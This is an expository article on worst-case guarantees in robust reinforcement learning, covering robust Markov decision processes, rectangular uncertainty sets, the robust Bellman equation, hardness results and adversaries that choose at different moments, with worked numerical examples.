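# Worst-case guarantees in robust reinforcement learning: what they assume and when they hold

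## What a worst-case guarantee says

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps so as to collect as much reward as possible. A common difficulty is that the environment in which the program ends up working may differ from the one its designers simulated or estimated from records. In robust reinforcement learning, researchers address this by specifying a set of possible environments and looking for behaviour that does acceptably well in the worst of them. The worst-case guarantee is a level below which the average performance of that behaviour will not fall in any environment in the set.

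### The underlying model

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which goes back to the 1950s. An MDP has a list of states (the situations the system can be in), a list of actions, a reward for each move from one state to another, and a transition kernel. The kernel is a table of next-state probabilities with one row for each pair of state and action. At each step the decision maker observes the state and picks an action, and the next state is drawn at random using the probabilities in the matching row. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

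A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy also uses what happened earlier. Either kind may randomise.

Rewards that arrive later count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, mentions an older reading on which $1-\gamma$ is the chance, at each step, that the process stops and pays nothing more. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ under a kernel $P$ is

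$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and the expectation averages over all the paths that chance might produce. If the kernel is known, the problem is well understood. Some stationary policy without any randomising is optimal from every starting state, and standard algorithms find it.

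A small example from Grand-Clément's notes has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to the bad one, and action 2 reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that reached the good state on every round would have a return of $0.9/(1-0.81)$, or about 4.74. Always choosing action 1 gives an expected return of $p$ times that amount.

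In practice, $p$ has to be estimated from a limited number of observations. The obvious approach, choosing the best policy as if the estimate were exact, leads to results that are worse than expected on average. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024), a review of the field, connects this problem to the "optimizer's curse": the option that looks best on uncertain estimates is often one whose merits the estimate exaggerates. In a sequential problem, the same error causes further harm at every later stage.

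### The robust problem

A robust MDP replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the collection of kernels that the designer wants to be protected against. Usually the designer starts from a nominal model, the best single estimate, and includes every kernel within some distance of it. The robust value of a policy is the lowest expected return it can get over all the kernels in the set, and the robust problem is to find the policy for which this lowest return is as high as possible:

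$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

In the example, suppose the best estimate of $p$ is 0.75 and the designer allows any value from 0.6 to 0.9. Action 1 is the better choice throughout that range, and the worst case is $p=0.6$. The robust value of always choosing action 1 is therefore $0.6 \times 4.74$, or about 2.84, which is the most any policy can guarantee over this set.

Now let $p$ be anything from 0 to 1. The best stationary policy tosses a fair coin on every visit to the start state, which guarantees about 2.37. Memory can help. Grand-Clément considers the case in which $p$ is exactly 0 or 1, and describes a policy that tosses a coin on the first round, observes where the chosen action led, and then keeps to whichever action leads to the good state. This policy guarantees about 4.29, compared with about 2.37 for the best stationary policy. It works only because $p$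 stays the same from one round to the next; if $p$ could change, the first round would reveal nothing about the second.

Researchers often describe the robust problem as a game. In the version in *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002), the decision maker chooses a policy, and an adversary observes it and picks the probabilities that minimise the policy's reward. The adversary, which some authors call "nature", represents the minimisation in the formula and need not be a real opponent.

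The guarantee applies to the average outcome. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes the decision maker as "risk neutral but ambiguity averse", which means pessimistic about which kernel is the true one but concerned only with the average outcome under that kernel. With $p=0.6$, action 1 leads to the bad state 40% of the time, so a particular run may go much worse than the guaranteed average of 2.84 without violating the guarantee.

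### A conditional promise

Write $\pi^*$ for the chosen policy, $v^*$ for its robust value and $P_0$ for the true kernel, the one that governs the system in deployment. The guarantee is then a conditional statement:

$$\text{if } P_0\in\mathcal{P},\quad\text{then } R(\pi^*,P_0)\ge v^*.$$

The proof takes one line. The robust value is the smallest of a collection of numbers, and if the true kernel is in the set, then $R(\pi^*,P_0)$ is one of those numbers, so it is at least the robust value. Neither this argument nor the much longer proofs that show how to compute $v^*$ help establish whether the true kernel is in the set.

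Suppose that in the example the true $p$ is 0.3. The policy with a guarantee of 2.84 then earns 1.42, while always choosing action 2 would earn 3.32. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the true kernel is in the set, and here it is not. A policy may still do well under a kernel outside the set, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

When the set is built from data, the condition holds only with some probability, called the coverage. Grand-Clément leaves as an exercise the proof that, if the observations come from a fixed true kernel, the probability that the policy earns at least its robust value is no smaller than the probability that the set contains that kernel. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build their method on this relation. From a history of observations, they derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability $1-\beta$. The policy with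 the best worst case over that region then achieves its robust value with a confidence of at least $1-\beta$. This is useful because the designer can choose $\beta$, but the guarantee now depends on the assumption that the policy will face the same process that generated the observations.

Adding kernels to the uncertainty set makes it easier to include the true kernel, but can only lower the robust value or leave it unchanged. A lower value is a weaker guarantee, and the policy may also be more conservative. Removing kernels can raise the guaranteed value but may exclude the true kernel, and then the guarantee no longer applies. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) states the aim as finding the smallest set for which the solution is still a lower bound on the return.

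### Where the idea came from

The problem is older than the name "robust MDP". Silver (1963) studied it in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. The usual starting point is *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973). Satia and Lave treated the unknown probabilities both as a game, in which the decision maker maximises the minimum return, and in a Bayesian way, by taking a weighted average over the possibilities.

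Most of the work that followed described the uncertainty with linear constraints, so the set was a polytope, a flat-sided solid in the space of probabilities. Ou and Bi write that the computations were heavy and that the polytopes could be a poor model of statistical error, which made the policies too conservative. Iyengar notes that the early papers, including Satia and Lave's, did not discuss how to construct the polytope.

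The modern theory comes from two independent pieces of work, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, that both reached journals in 2005. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* is the short version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's longer paper. Both pieces of work build their sets of transition probabilities from statistical confidence regions and extend dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". They also stated that their solutions tolerate arbitrary changes in the transition probabilities only "within given sets".

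Their treatment of time is a good example of a conservative choice. Accurate confidence regions are easier to build for a kernel that never changes, but the finite-horizon game against such a kernel seemed hard to solve. So they kept the regions and solved a game in which the kernel may change at every step. An adversary with more options can do at least as much damage, so the answer is still a valid bound for the original problem.

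Iyengar put more weight on rectangularity, the property that makes the method work. It allows the adversary to choose the worst row for each situation separately. He called it "a sort of independence assumption" and warned that it is not always appropriate. Wiesemann and colleagues later proved that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) still describes the finite robust MDP as the common way to model a robust reinforcement learning task, and cites the 2005 papers for it.

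### Dynamics, observations and other agents

Everything so far concerns errors in the transition kernel. A deployed system can also go wrong because the agent misperceives its situation or because other agents behave in ways the designer did not expect. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than sixty simulated tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) classify disruptions by whether they affect the agent's observations, its actions, or the environment. They argue that existing robust policies are fragile partly because each one addresses a single type of disruption.

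A guarantee about the kernel does not cover bad observations, although in both cases the agent ends up somewhere it did not expect. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) contrasts the robust MDP, in which the true state changes, with a model in which only the observation does. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes the second model in more detail. The true state is $s$, but the agent sees a perturbed state $\hat{s}$ and acts as its policy prescribes for $\hat{s}$, while the environment continues from $s$. In effect the agent is running a different policy from the one in the theorem, and the inequality above applies only to $\pi^*$.

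Suppose the uncertainty set for a warehouse robot lets the chance of a skid on each turn vary between 1 and 5 per cent. A smudged camera makes a shelf look like an open aisle, and the robot drives into it. The skid probabilities stayed in their range, so the true kernel was in the set, but the guarantee did not protect against the crash. Describing the misreading as a change in the kernel would mean replacing the row for one action with the row for another, a far larger change than a set built around small estimation errors would normally allow.

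A designer can include another agent, such as a driver or a robot, in the kernel as long as it behaves in a fixed way in each state. If the agent remembers, learns or plans against the policy, its behaviour in the same state differs from one visit to the next, so no single row of the kernel describes it. A model in which the kernel may change at every step can still cover such an agent, but only if the uncertainty set includes every effect the agent can have. One of the tasks that Gu and colleagues built has a second robot arm that tries to stop the first from succeeding. A set that covers only errors in the first arm's weight or friction contains no kernel in which the second arm blocks it.

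This is also why it matters to distinguish the adversary in the mathematics from an attacker, which is a real party or trained program that tries to make a deployed policy fail. *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) separates accidents from deliberate deception among the things that can go wrong after deployment. The adversary represents both, as long as they stay inside the set. No attacker within the set can do more damage than the adversary, because the robust value already assumes the most harmful choice. But an attacker has good reason to look for a way out of the set, which the adversary cannot leave.

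In a small demonstration, Gu and colleagues used a language model to choose the false readings shown to a simulated four-legged robot. Performance fell further than it did under uniform random noise with the same limits, 0.2 to 0.8. The robot's policy came from a standard training method and carried no guarantee, so the result does not contradict any theorem. It suggests that performing well under random noise is weak evidence that a policy will perform well under attack.

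Applying a worst-case guarantee to a working system therefore takes several conditions:

- **Product structure.** The set has to be rectangular, or have some other structure that makes its worst case computable.
- **Timing.** The model has to be right about whether the kernel can change between steps, and about what the adversary knows when it chooses. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introductory survey, treat this and the links between states as the two factors that settle what "worst case" means.
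- **Dependence.** If the set assumes that errors in different states are linked, or that they will not all occur together, reality has to agree.
- **Coverage.** The set has to contain the true kernel.
- **Accurate observation.** The agent has to see the true state, or the model has to allow for the errors.
- **A fixed set of threats.** Whatever disturbs the system has to stay within the limits that the designer wrote down beforehand.
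- **The right objective.** Expected return has to measure what people actually want protected.

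## How rectangularity makes the worst case computable

To find the robust value of a policy, an algorithm has to find the worst kernel in the uncertainty set. Suppose a model has 100 states, one action in each, and three candidate rows of next-state probabilities per state. If the set is rectangular, meaning that every combination of rows is possible, it contains $3^{100}$ kernels, too many for any computer to try. But because every combination is possible, the algorithm can look for the worst row in each state separately, and one round of that takes only 300 evaluations.

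### Product sets

In the simplest version, the designer chooses a set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ of permitted rows for each pair of state $s$ and action $a$. The uncertainty set then contains every kernel that takes one permitted row from each of these sets:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{(s,a)}\mathcal{P}_{sa},\qquad \mathcal{P}_{sa}\subseteq\Delta(\mathcal{S}).$$

Here $\Delta(\mathcal{S})$ is the set of all probability distributions over the states, and the product sign means that each row can be chosen independently of the others. An uncertainty set with this property is sa-rectangular. In a typical case, each row can be any distribution within a fixed distance of its estimate.

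An s-rectangular set is a product over states only:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s},\qquad \mathcal{P}_{s}\subseteq\Delta(\mathcal{S})^{\mathcal{A}}.$$

Each element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains one row for each action in state $s$. Rows in different states still vary independently, but rows for different actions in the same state may depend on one another. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, but the converse does not hold.

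To picture the difference, suppose a model has just three uncertain probabilities. Let $x$ and $y$ belong to two actions in one state, and $z$ to an action in another. Each kernel is then a point in three-dimensional space, and the uncertainty set is a solid.

- **A box** with its sides along the axes is sa-rectangular, because any permitted $x$ can go with any permitted $y$ and $z$.
- **An upright cylinder** is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. The pair $(x,y)$ has to stay within a disc, so a high $x$ may rule out a high $y$, but every point of the disc goes with every height $z$.
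- **A ball** is neither, because the range of $z$ depends on $x$ and $y$.

The three-state example from the previous section resembles the cylinder because the single number $p$ sets both rows of the start state. No other state has any uncertainty, so the set is s-rectangular. Grand-Clément gives a general test in which any two kernels in the set are combined into a third by copying, for each state, all the rows from one or the other. If the result always lies in the set, the set is s-rectangular.

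Satia and Lave had already studied sa-rectangular sets in 1973, and the sets in Iyengar's work and in Nilim and El Ghaoui's were also sa-rectangular. Wiesemann and colleagues introduced the name "s-rectangular" and extended the main results to s-rectangular sets.

### The robust Bellman equation

In dynamic programming, the equation that links each state's value to the values of its possible successors is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For an sa-rectangular set, the robust version adds a minimum over the permitted rows:

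$$v(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

For each action, the minimum is the lowest total of immediate reward and discounted future value that any row gives. The maximum is over actions, so it selects the action whose lowest total is highest. Each state has one such equation, and the values $v(s)$ must satisfy all of them at once.

In an s-rectangular set, the rows for different actions depend on one another, so the adversary cannot choose the worst row for each action separately. It has to choose a bundle that is bad on average for whatever mixture of actions the policy plays. Write $d(a)$ for the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The equation becomes

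$$v(s)=\max_{d\in\Delta(\mathcal{A})}\;\min_{(p_a)\in\mathcal{P}_{s}}\;\sum_{a}d(a)\sum_{s'}p_a(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

To evaluate one fixed policy, drop the maximum and insert that policy's own probabilities for $d$.

Robust value iteration solves these equations by repeated substitution. It starts from any guess, such as zero in every state, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats until the values converge.

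Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works. At each step it fails for good with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and a failed machine earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. A working machine is worth more than a failed one, so the worst failure probability is 0.15, and the equation for the working state is

$$v=1+0.9\times0.85\,v=1+0.765\,v.$$

Starting from zero, the iterates 1, 1.765, 2.350, ... approach the robust value, $1/(1-0.765)$, or about 4.26. If the failure probability were known to be 0.10, the middle of the range, the machine would be worth 5.26.

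Adding a second action shows how the minimum can change the decision. Suppose the operator can also run the machine slowly, earning 0.7 per step with a failure probability between 0.04 and 0.06. At the middle of each range, the fast setting is worth 5.26 and the slow one 4.83, so an operator who trusted the estimates would run the machine fast. In the worst case, the fast setting is worth 4.26 and the slow one 4.55, so the robust policy runs it slowly. Value iteration picks the fast setting in the early rounds, which cover only a few steps, because higher earnings matter more than a longer life over so short a period. It picks the slow setting from the ninth round on, once the estimated value of a working machine has passed 3.70.

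### Why the iteration gives the right answer

Value iteration settles down because each round brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose that two guesses differ by at most $\delta$ in every state. Under any given row, the expected value of the next state then also differs by at most $\delta$, because an average cannot shift by more than the numbers that go into it. Discounting reduces the difference to at most $\gamma\delta$. If every candidate moves by at most $\gamma\delta$, then so does the smallest candidate, and so does the largest of the smallest ones. The minimum and the maximum therefore cannot widen the gap. With $T$ for one round of updating,

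$$\max_s|Tv(s)-Tw(s)|\;\le\;\gamma\,\max_s|v(s)-w(s)|.$$

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, a set of values that the update leaves unchanged, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most $\gamma$.

This also gives a rule for when to stop. According to Grand-Clément, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ once a further round would change no value by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$. For the machine at its fast setting and an error of 0.01, this threshold is 0.001. The general bound guarantees that the iteration reaches it within 70 rounds, but it takes only 26, because the chance of failure makes the error shrink to 0.765 times its previous size each round instead of 0.9 times.

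The same update is a contraction for any closed uncertainty set, so the iteration converges even without rectangularity. The product structure ensures that the limit equals the robust value. Each state's equation selects its own worst rows, and the solution describes a system in which all of these rows hold at once. If the set is a product, it contains the kernel made of these rows, so a permitted kernel produces the computed value. Otherwise, there may be no permitted kernel that contains all of the selected rows. The computed value is still a valid lower bound, but it may be lower than the true worst case.

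Another way to see this is to fix the policy and treat the adversary as the decision maker in its own MDP, as Grand-Clément does. The states are the same, the adversary's actions in state $s$ are the bundles in $\mathcal{P}_s$, and the rewards change sign. Ordinary MDPs are easy to solve because a policy can choose its action in each state independently, which makes the set of stationary policies a product. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose its bundle in each state independently too, so the standard theory applies to the adversary's problem. One consequence is that a single kernel is the worst from every starting state.

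### When the best policy has to randomise

For sa-rectangular sets, there is always an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action in a given state. In the equation, the adversary chooses the worst row for each action separately, so its choices do not depend on how often the policy uses each action. A mixture of actions therefore earns a weighted average of their worst-case values, which cannot exceed the largest of these values.

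In an s-rectangular set, a bundle that is bad for one action may be good for another, so randomizing between them can improve the worst case. This is why the fair coin does best in the three-state example with $p$ anywhere between 0 and 1. Either action alone guarantees only 0, because $p$ could be 0 or 1. If the set let the two rows vary separately, both actions could lead to the bad state with certainty, and no policy could guarantee more than 0.

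The optimal mixing probabilities can be irrational even when every number in the problem is rational, so an algorithm that works with fractions can only approximate them. Grand-Clément describes an example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of ½, in which a single uncertain probability again affects both actions in opposite ways. Under any deterministic policy, the adversary can keep the process in the starting state forever, where it earns nothing. The optimal policy plays the first action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, about 0.73, and guarantees a return of about 0.85. If $\mathcal{P}_s$ has dimension $k$, an optimal policy never needs to mix more than $k+1$ actions in state $s$, so two are enough when there is one uncertain parameter.

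For s-rectangular sets, these results also require convexity, meaning the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The previous section described a policy with memory that guarantees about 4.29 when $p$ can only be 0 or 1. That two-member set is s-rectangular but not convex. Filling in the values between 0 and 1 adds $p=0.5$, under which both actions reach the good state half the time and every policy, with or without memory, earns about 2.37, so memory no longer helps. Every closed, convex s-rectangular set has a stationary optimal policy. An sa-rectangular set has one even without convexity.

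### What goes wrong without the product structure

In another example, slightly simplified from Grand-Clément's notes, an unknown number $p$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, affects two states. In state A, the best action earns $1-p$ on average. In state B, the agent chooses between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that earns $2p-1$ on average. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

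A policy that starts in B should play safe, because the gamble loses 1 if $p=0$. Now suppose that the process starts in A or B with equal probability, and consider a policy that gambles half the time in B. Its expected return is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14,$$

whatever $p$ is. The gamble pays best exactly when state A pays worst, so it works as insurance. The robust Bellman equation cannot take account of this. It assumes $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B, which cannot both be true, and so it values the policy at $-\tfrac14$. It would recommend the safe action in B, for a guarantee of 0. The example also shows that without rectangularity there may be no single policy that is best from every starting point, since the right choice in B depends on whether the process might have started in A.

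The true worst case is easy to find by hand here, but it may be hard to find in large problems. Wiesemann and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-hard, and this holds even for evaluating a single fixed policy. Grand-Clément proves the fixed-policy case by adapting an argument from Joel Goh and coauthors, reducing a well-known graph problem to a question about a robust value.

The puzzle is to decide whether $n$ points joined by one-way links have a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route along the links that visits every point exactly once and returns to where it began. This problem is NP-hard. In the translation, each point becomes a state with a single action, so there is only one policy. The process starts at a chosen state $s_0$ and earns 1 every time it is there and 0 elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that uses only the existing links and for which the probabilities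 of entering each state, summed over all the states the process could come from, equal 1. This set is convex and has a short description, but the condition on the sums makes the rows of different states depend on each other.

The adversary wants the process to stay away from $s_0$ for as long as possible. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps between one visit to $s_0$ and the next. The process starts afresh at each visit, so the expected return is

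$$R(P)=\frac{1}{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]}.$$

Because of the extra condition, the process spends equal time, in the long run, at every point it can reach from $s_0$. The average of $\tau$ is therefore the number of those points, which is at most $n$. Jensen's inequality, a standard fact about averages of curved functions, gives $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\ge\gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}\ge\gamma^n$. It follows that

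$$R(P)\ge\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

and the two sides are equal only if every return takes exactly $n$ steps.

If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the kernel that follows it with certainty returns every $n$ steps and reaches this bound. Conversely, suppose a kernel reaches the bound, possibly while moving at random. By a theorem of Birkhoff, every kernel in this set is a weighted average of deterministic kernels, each of which moves the points around in one or more closed loops. If the loop through $s_0$ in one of these had fewer than $n$ points, the process would sometimes follow that loop and return early, which contradicts the assumption that every return takes $n$ steps. The loop therefore contains all $n$ points and is a Hamiltonian cycle.

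Anyone who can compute the worst-case return can therefore tell whether a Hamiltonian cycle exists by checking whether the return equals $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, where $n$ is the number of points. With six points and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.13 if there is a Hamiltonian cycle and 3.69 if the links form only two separate triangles.

Without the extra condition, each point's outgoing probabilities could vary independently, so the set would be rectangular. Value iteration would then quickly find the worst case, which might be a loop that never returns to $s_0$. The problem is hard only because the condition makes the rows of the transition matrix depend on each other.

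### Why only rectangular sets will do

The NP-hardness of the general problem leaves open whether some useful family of non-rectangular sets might still work with the Bellman equation. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) answered most of this question in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They call a set compatible with dynamic programming if the Bellman equation gives the correct worst-case return for every stationary policy, choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution. They proved that, among closed, convex sets, only the rectangular ones are compatible.

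The proof depends on what they call the simultaneous solvability property. Let $V$ assign a number to every combination of state, action and next state, and let $P_s$ be the rows that kernel $P$ has for state $s$. For each state, look for the kernels that minimise the weighted sum $\langle P_s,V_s\rangle$, in which the probabilities in $P_s$ multiply the matching numbers in $V$. The property holds if at least one kernel is a minimiser for all the states at once, whatever $V$ is:

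$$\text{for every }V\text{, some }Q\in\mathcal{P}\text{ satisfies}\quad\langle Q_s,V_s\rangle\le\langle P_s,V_s\rangle\quad\text{for all }s\text{ and all }P\in\mathcal{P}.$$

The example with states A and B fails this test. With $V$ equal to the rewards, A's minimum requires $p=1$ and B's requires $p=0$.

The following argument shows that compatibility implies the property. The Bellman values never exceed the true values under any permitted kernel, in any state. If they also give the correct worst-case return from a starting state chosen uniformly at random, the worst kernel must match them in every state, since an excess in even one state would raise the average. For any $V$, this applies to the problem with reward $V$, discount factor 0 and a policy that plays all actions equally often. The kernel that matches the Bellman values in this problem minimises the weighted sum in every state.

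To prove the reverse, we build $V$ from any policy's Bellman values by adding the immediate rewards to the discounted values of the next states and weighting the totals by the policy's action probabilities. A kernel that minimises every state's sum for this $V$ satisfies the policy's Bellman equation. The Bellman values are therefore the policy's true values under that kernel, so the lower bound is exact.

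It remains to show that a closed, convex set with this property is a product. Choose one corner of the permitted bundles in each state, independently of the other states. For each state, choose $V_s$ so that this corner is the only minimiser. (This may be possible only for points arbitrarily close to the corner, but that is enough because the set is closed.) By the property, a single kernel minimises in every state, so its rows must be the chosen corners. Every combination of corners is therefore in the set, and so is everything between them, because the set is convex.

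Convexity matters here too, because a nonconvex set can have the simultaneous solvability property without being rectangular. Grand-Clément and colleagues describe a set of five kernels that, in a plot of two probabilities, are the four corners of a square and its centre. The set is not rectangular, since it contains the centre but not the midpoints of the sides. It still has the property because some corner is always at least as bad as the centre. The worst case is therefore the same as for the four corners alone, which do form a rectangular set, so the exception does not avoid rectangularity in practice.

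The requirement that the equation work for all rewards is a more serious limitation. In an ordinary MDP, a reward that depends on the next state can be replaced by its average over the next states without changing the optimal policy. In a robust MDP, that average depends on the unknown kernel, so the replacement is not generally possible. If the equation only has to work for rewards that do not depend on the next state, some non-rectangular sets become compatible, including certain models in which a few common factors determine all the rows. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that each of these sets gives every stationary policy the same worst-case return as the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so the guarantee is no less cautious even though the non-rectangular set may describe the uncertainty more accurately.

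The theorem rules out any other general family of convex sets for which the ordinary Bellman method always works. It does not show that every non-rectangular problem is intractable, since a particular problem may have enough structure for a special method, and approximations exist. Grand-Clément's notes include a related theorem that a closed, convex set is s-rectangular if, for all rewards and discount factors, it has a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution.

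### An assumption made for computation

Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write that they and others assume a convex, s-rectangular set "to preserve tractability". They also compare how much computation different sets require for one update of a policy gradient method, which improves a policy in small steps. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, an update without robustness takes about $S^2A$ operations. With standard convex optimisation, a robust update takes about $S^4A$ operations for an sa-rectangular set and $S^4A^3$ for an s-rectangular one. For 100 states and 10 actions, these come to $10^5$, $10^9$ and $10^{11}$. Their comparison lists the problem as "NP-hard" for convex sets with no product structure.

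The amount of computation also depends heavily on the set's shape within each state. For balls around the nominal model, Kumar and colleagues bring the computation back to about $S^2A$, because the minimum reduces to a formula: the ordinary update minus a penalty that grows with the size of the ball and the spread of the values. For the machine at its fast setting, moving the failure probability from 0.10 to 0.15 changes two entries of the row by 0.05 each, a total of 0.1. If the ball limits this total to 0.1, the penalty is $0.9\times0.1$ times half the gap between the highest and lowest values, or $0.045v$. Subtracting it from the ordinary update, $1+0.81v$, gives $1+0.765v$, as before. To keep the formula simple, Kumar and colleagues do not check that all the probabilities stay non-negative. They acknowledge that the set may then include "absurd models" and make the policy more conservative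 than it needs to be.

*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) speeds up the computation while keeping the probabilities valid. It deals with sets in which all the actions in a state share one budget for deviations from the nominal rows. The adversary therefore cannot make every action as bad as possible at once, which usually leads to better policies than an sa-rectangular set does. The algorithms split each Bellman update into a few simpler problems, each of which involves finding the distribution closest to a nominal row among those that meet a given condition. They run several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and are often slower than the algorithms for ordinary MDPs by only a logarithmic factor.

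These are good computational reasons to use rectangular sets, but the theorems give no evidence that errors in different rows of a real system are independent. They are often dependent. For example, if the machine's bearings are more worn than the designer believed, it is more likely to fail at both settings. A rectangular set then includes combinations of rows that could never occur together. The guarantee still holds as long as the set contains every kernel that could occur, but it may be weaker than necessary.

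## What the adversary sees before it chooses

The robust values computed so far assume a static adversary, which picks one kernel before the first step and keeps it. Real environments often change while a policy is running, because tides turn, machines wear out and other agents react. Grand-Clément therefore also studies an adaptive adversary, which picks a kernel from the same uncertainty set at every step. The harm it can do depends partly on what it knows when it chooses.

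### Three ways to time the choice

At each step the process is in some state, the policy picks an action, and the next state is drawn at random from the kernel's row for that state and action. The adversary must choose before that draw, and it can do so at one of three moments. In every case it remembers all the earlier states and actions.

- **After the action.** The adversary sees the current state and the action, and then picks the row that applies.
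- **Between the state and the action.** It sees the current state and picks a bundle of rows, one for each action, before it learns which action the policy has drawn.
- **Before the state.** It picks a whole kernel, knowing only what happened up to the previous step.

More information can only help the adversary, so the worst-case return is lowest when it chooses after seeing the action and highest when it chooses before seeing the state. A static adversary is no stronger than an adaptive one, because the adaptive one can pick the same kernel every time.

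Suilen and colleagues give an example with a single decision between two actions, each of which leads to a payoff of either 50 or 100. An unknown number $x$, between 0.1 and 0.9, is both the chance that action $a$ leads to 50 and the chance that action $b$ leads to 100. If the adversary sees the action, it sets $x=0.9$ against $a$ and $x=0.1$ against $b$, so either action earns 55 on average. If it has to choose without seeing the action, a policy that tosses a fair coin earns 75 on average whatever $x$ is.

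The coin is essential here because the adversary knows the policy. If the policy always played $a$, the adversary would know the action in advance and could again hold the return to 55. A policy that never randomises has the same worst case whether the adversary chooses just before or just after the action.

The adversary's knowledge of the state can matter just as much. In the previous section's example with states A and B, the robust Bellman equation used $p=1$ in A and $p=0$ in B, so it valued a policy at −¼ although the policy earned ¼ for every fixed $p$. An adversary that sees the starting state before setting $p$ can make the same choices. The policy then earns −¼ on average, so the Bellman equation's value is correct.

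### The rectangular extension

This agreement is an instance of a general rule. The s-rectangular extension of an uncertainty set collects, for each state, every bundle of rows that some kernel in the set has there, and then allows all combinations of these bundles:

$$\mathrm{Rec}_s(\mathcal{P})=\prod_{s}\{P_s : P\in\mathcal{P}\}.$$

The sa-rectangular extension, $\mathrm{Rec}_{sa}(\mathcal{P})$, does the same with single rows. The two extensions are the smallest s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets that contain $\mathcal{P}$, so a set that is already rectangular in either sense equals the corresponding extension. In the earlier picture, where each kernel is a point in three-dimensional space, the s-rectangular extension of a ball is the upright cylinder that just encloses it, and the sa-rectangular extension is the enclosing cube.

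Suppose that the policy $\pi$ is stationary and that the adversary chooses between the state and the action. Write $\kappa$ for the adversary's plan, which specifies its choice after every possible history. Grand-Clément proves that the worst plan does exactly as much damage as the worst fixed kernel in the s-rectangular extension:

$$\inf_{\kappa}R(\pi,\kappa)=\min_{P\in\mathrm{Rec}_s(\mathcal{P})}R(\pi,P).$$

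For an adversary that chooses after the action, the same equation holds with the sa-rectangular extension.

For any kernel in the s-rectangular extension, each state's bundle comes from some kernel in the original set, although different states may need different kernels. An adversary that sees the state can switch to the right kernel for that state each time, so it can reproduce the extended kernel exactly. The adaptive adversary therefore does at least as much damage as the worst kernel in the extension.

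The adversary cannot do more than a fixed kernel in the extension, because memory does not help it. Against a stationary policy, as in the previous section, it faces an ordinary MDP, which has a stationary solution. That solution assigns one bundle to each state, and such an assignment is a kernel in the extension.

If the policy is stationary, a guarantee computed for a fixed kernel in a rectangular uncertainty set also holds when the kernel can change at every step, depending on the full history and the policy's actions. Each kernel must still belong to the set, and the environment must act only through the transitions, not by altering what the policy observes.

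Take the machine from the previous section at its fast setting, with a failure probability $q$ between 0.05 and 0.15 and a robust value of about 4.26. Whatever $q$ is at a particular step,

$$1+0.9\,(1-q)\times4.26\;\ge\;4.26,$$

up to rounding, with equality at $q=0.15$. The reward for the step plus the discounted bound for the next one is never less than the bound itself. Applying this inequality at one step after another shows that the expected return is at least 4.26. Nothing in the argument requires $q$ to be the same at two different steps, so it may drift, jump or rise whenever the machine has been running well.

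The same result shows that linking the rows of different states does not make the guarantee less cautious if the environment can choose again after seeing the state. The worst case is then that of the rectangular extension. A limit on how quickly the environment may change would restrain the adversary, but none of the three models includes one.

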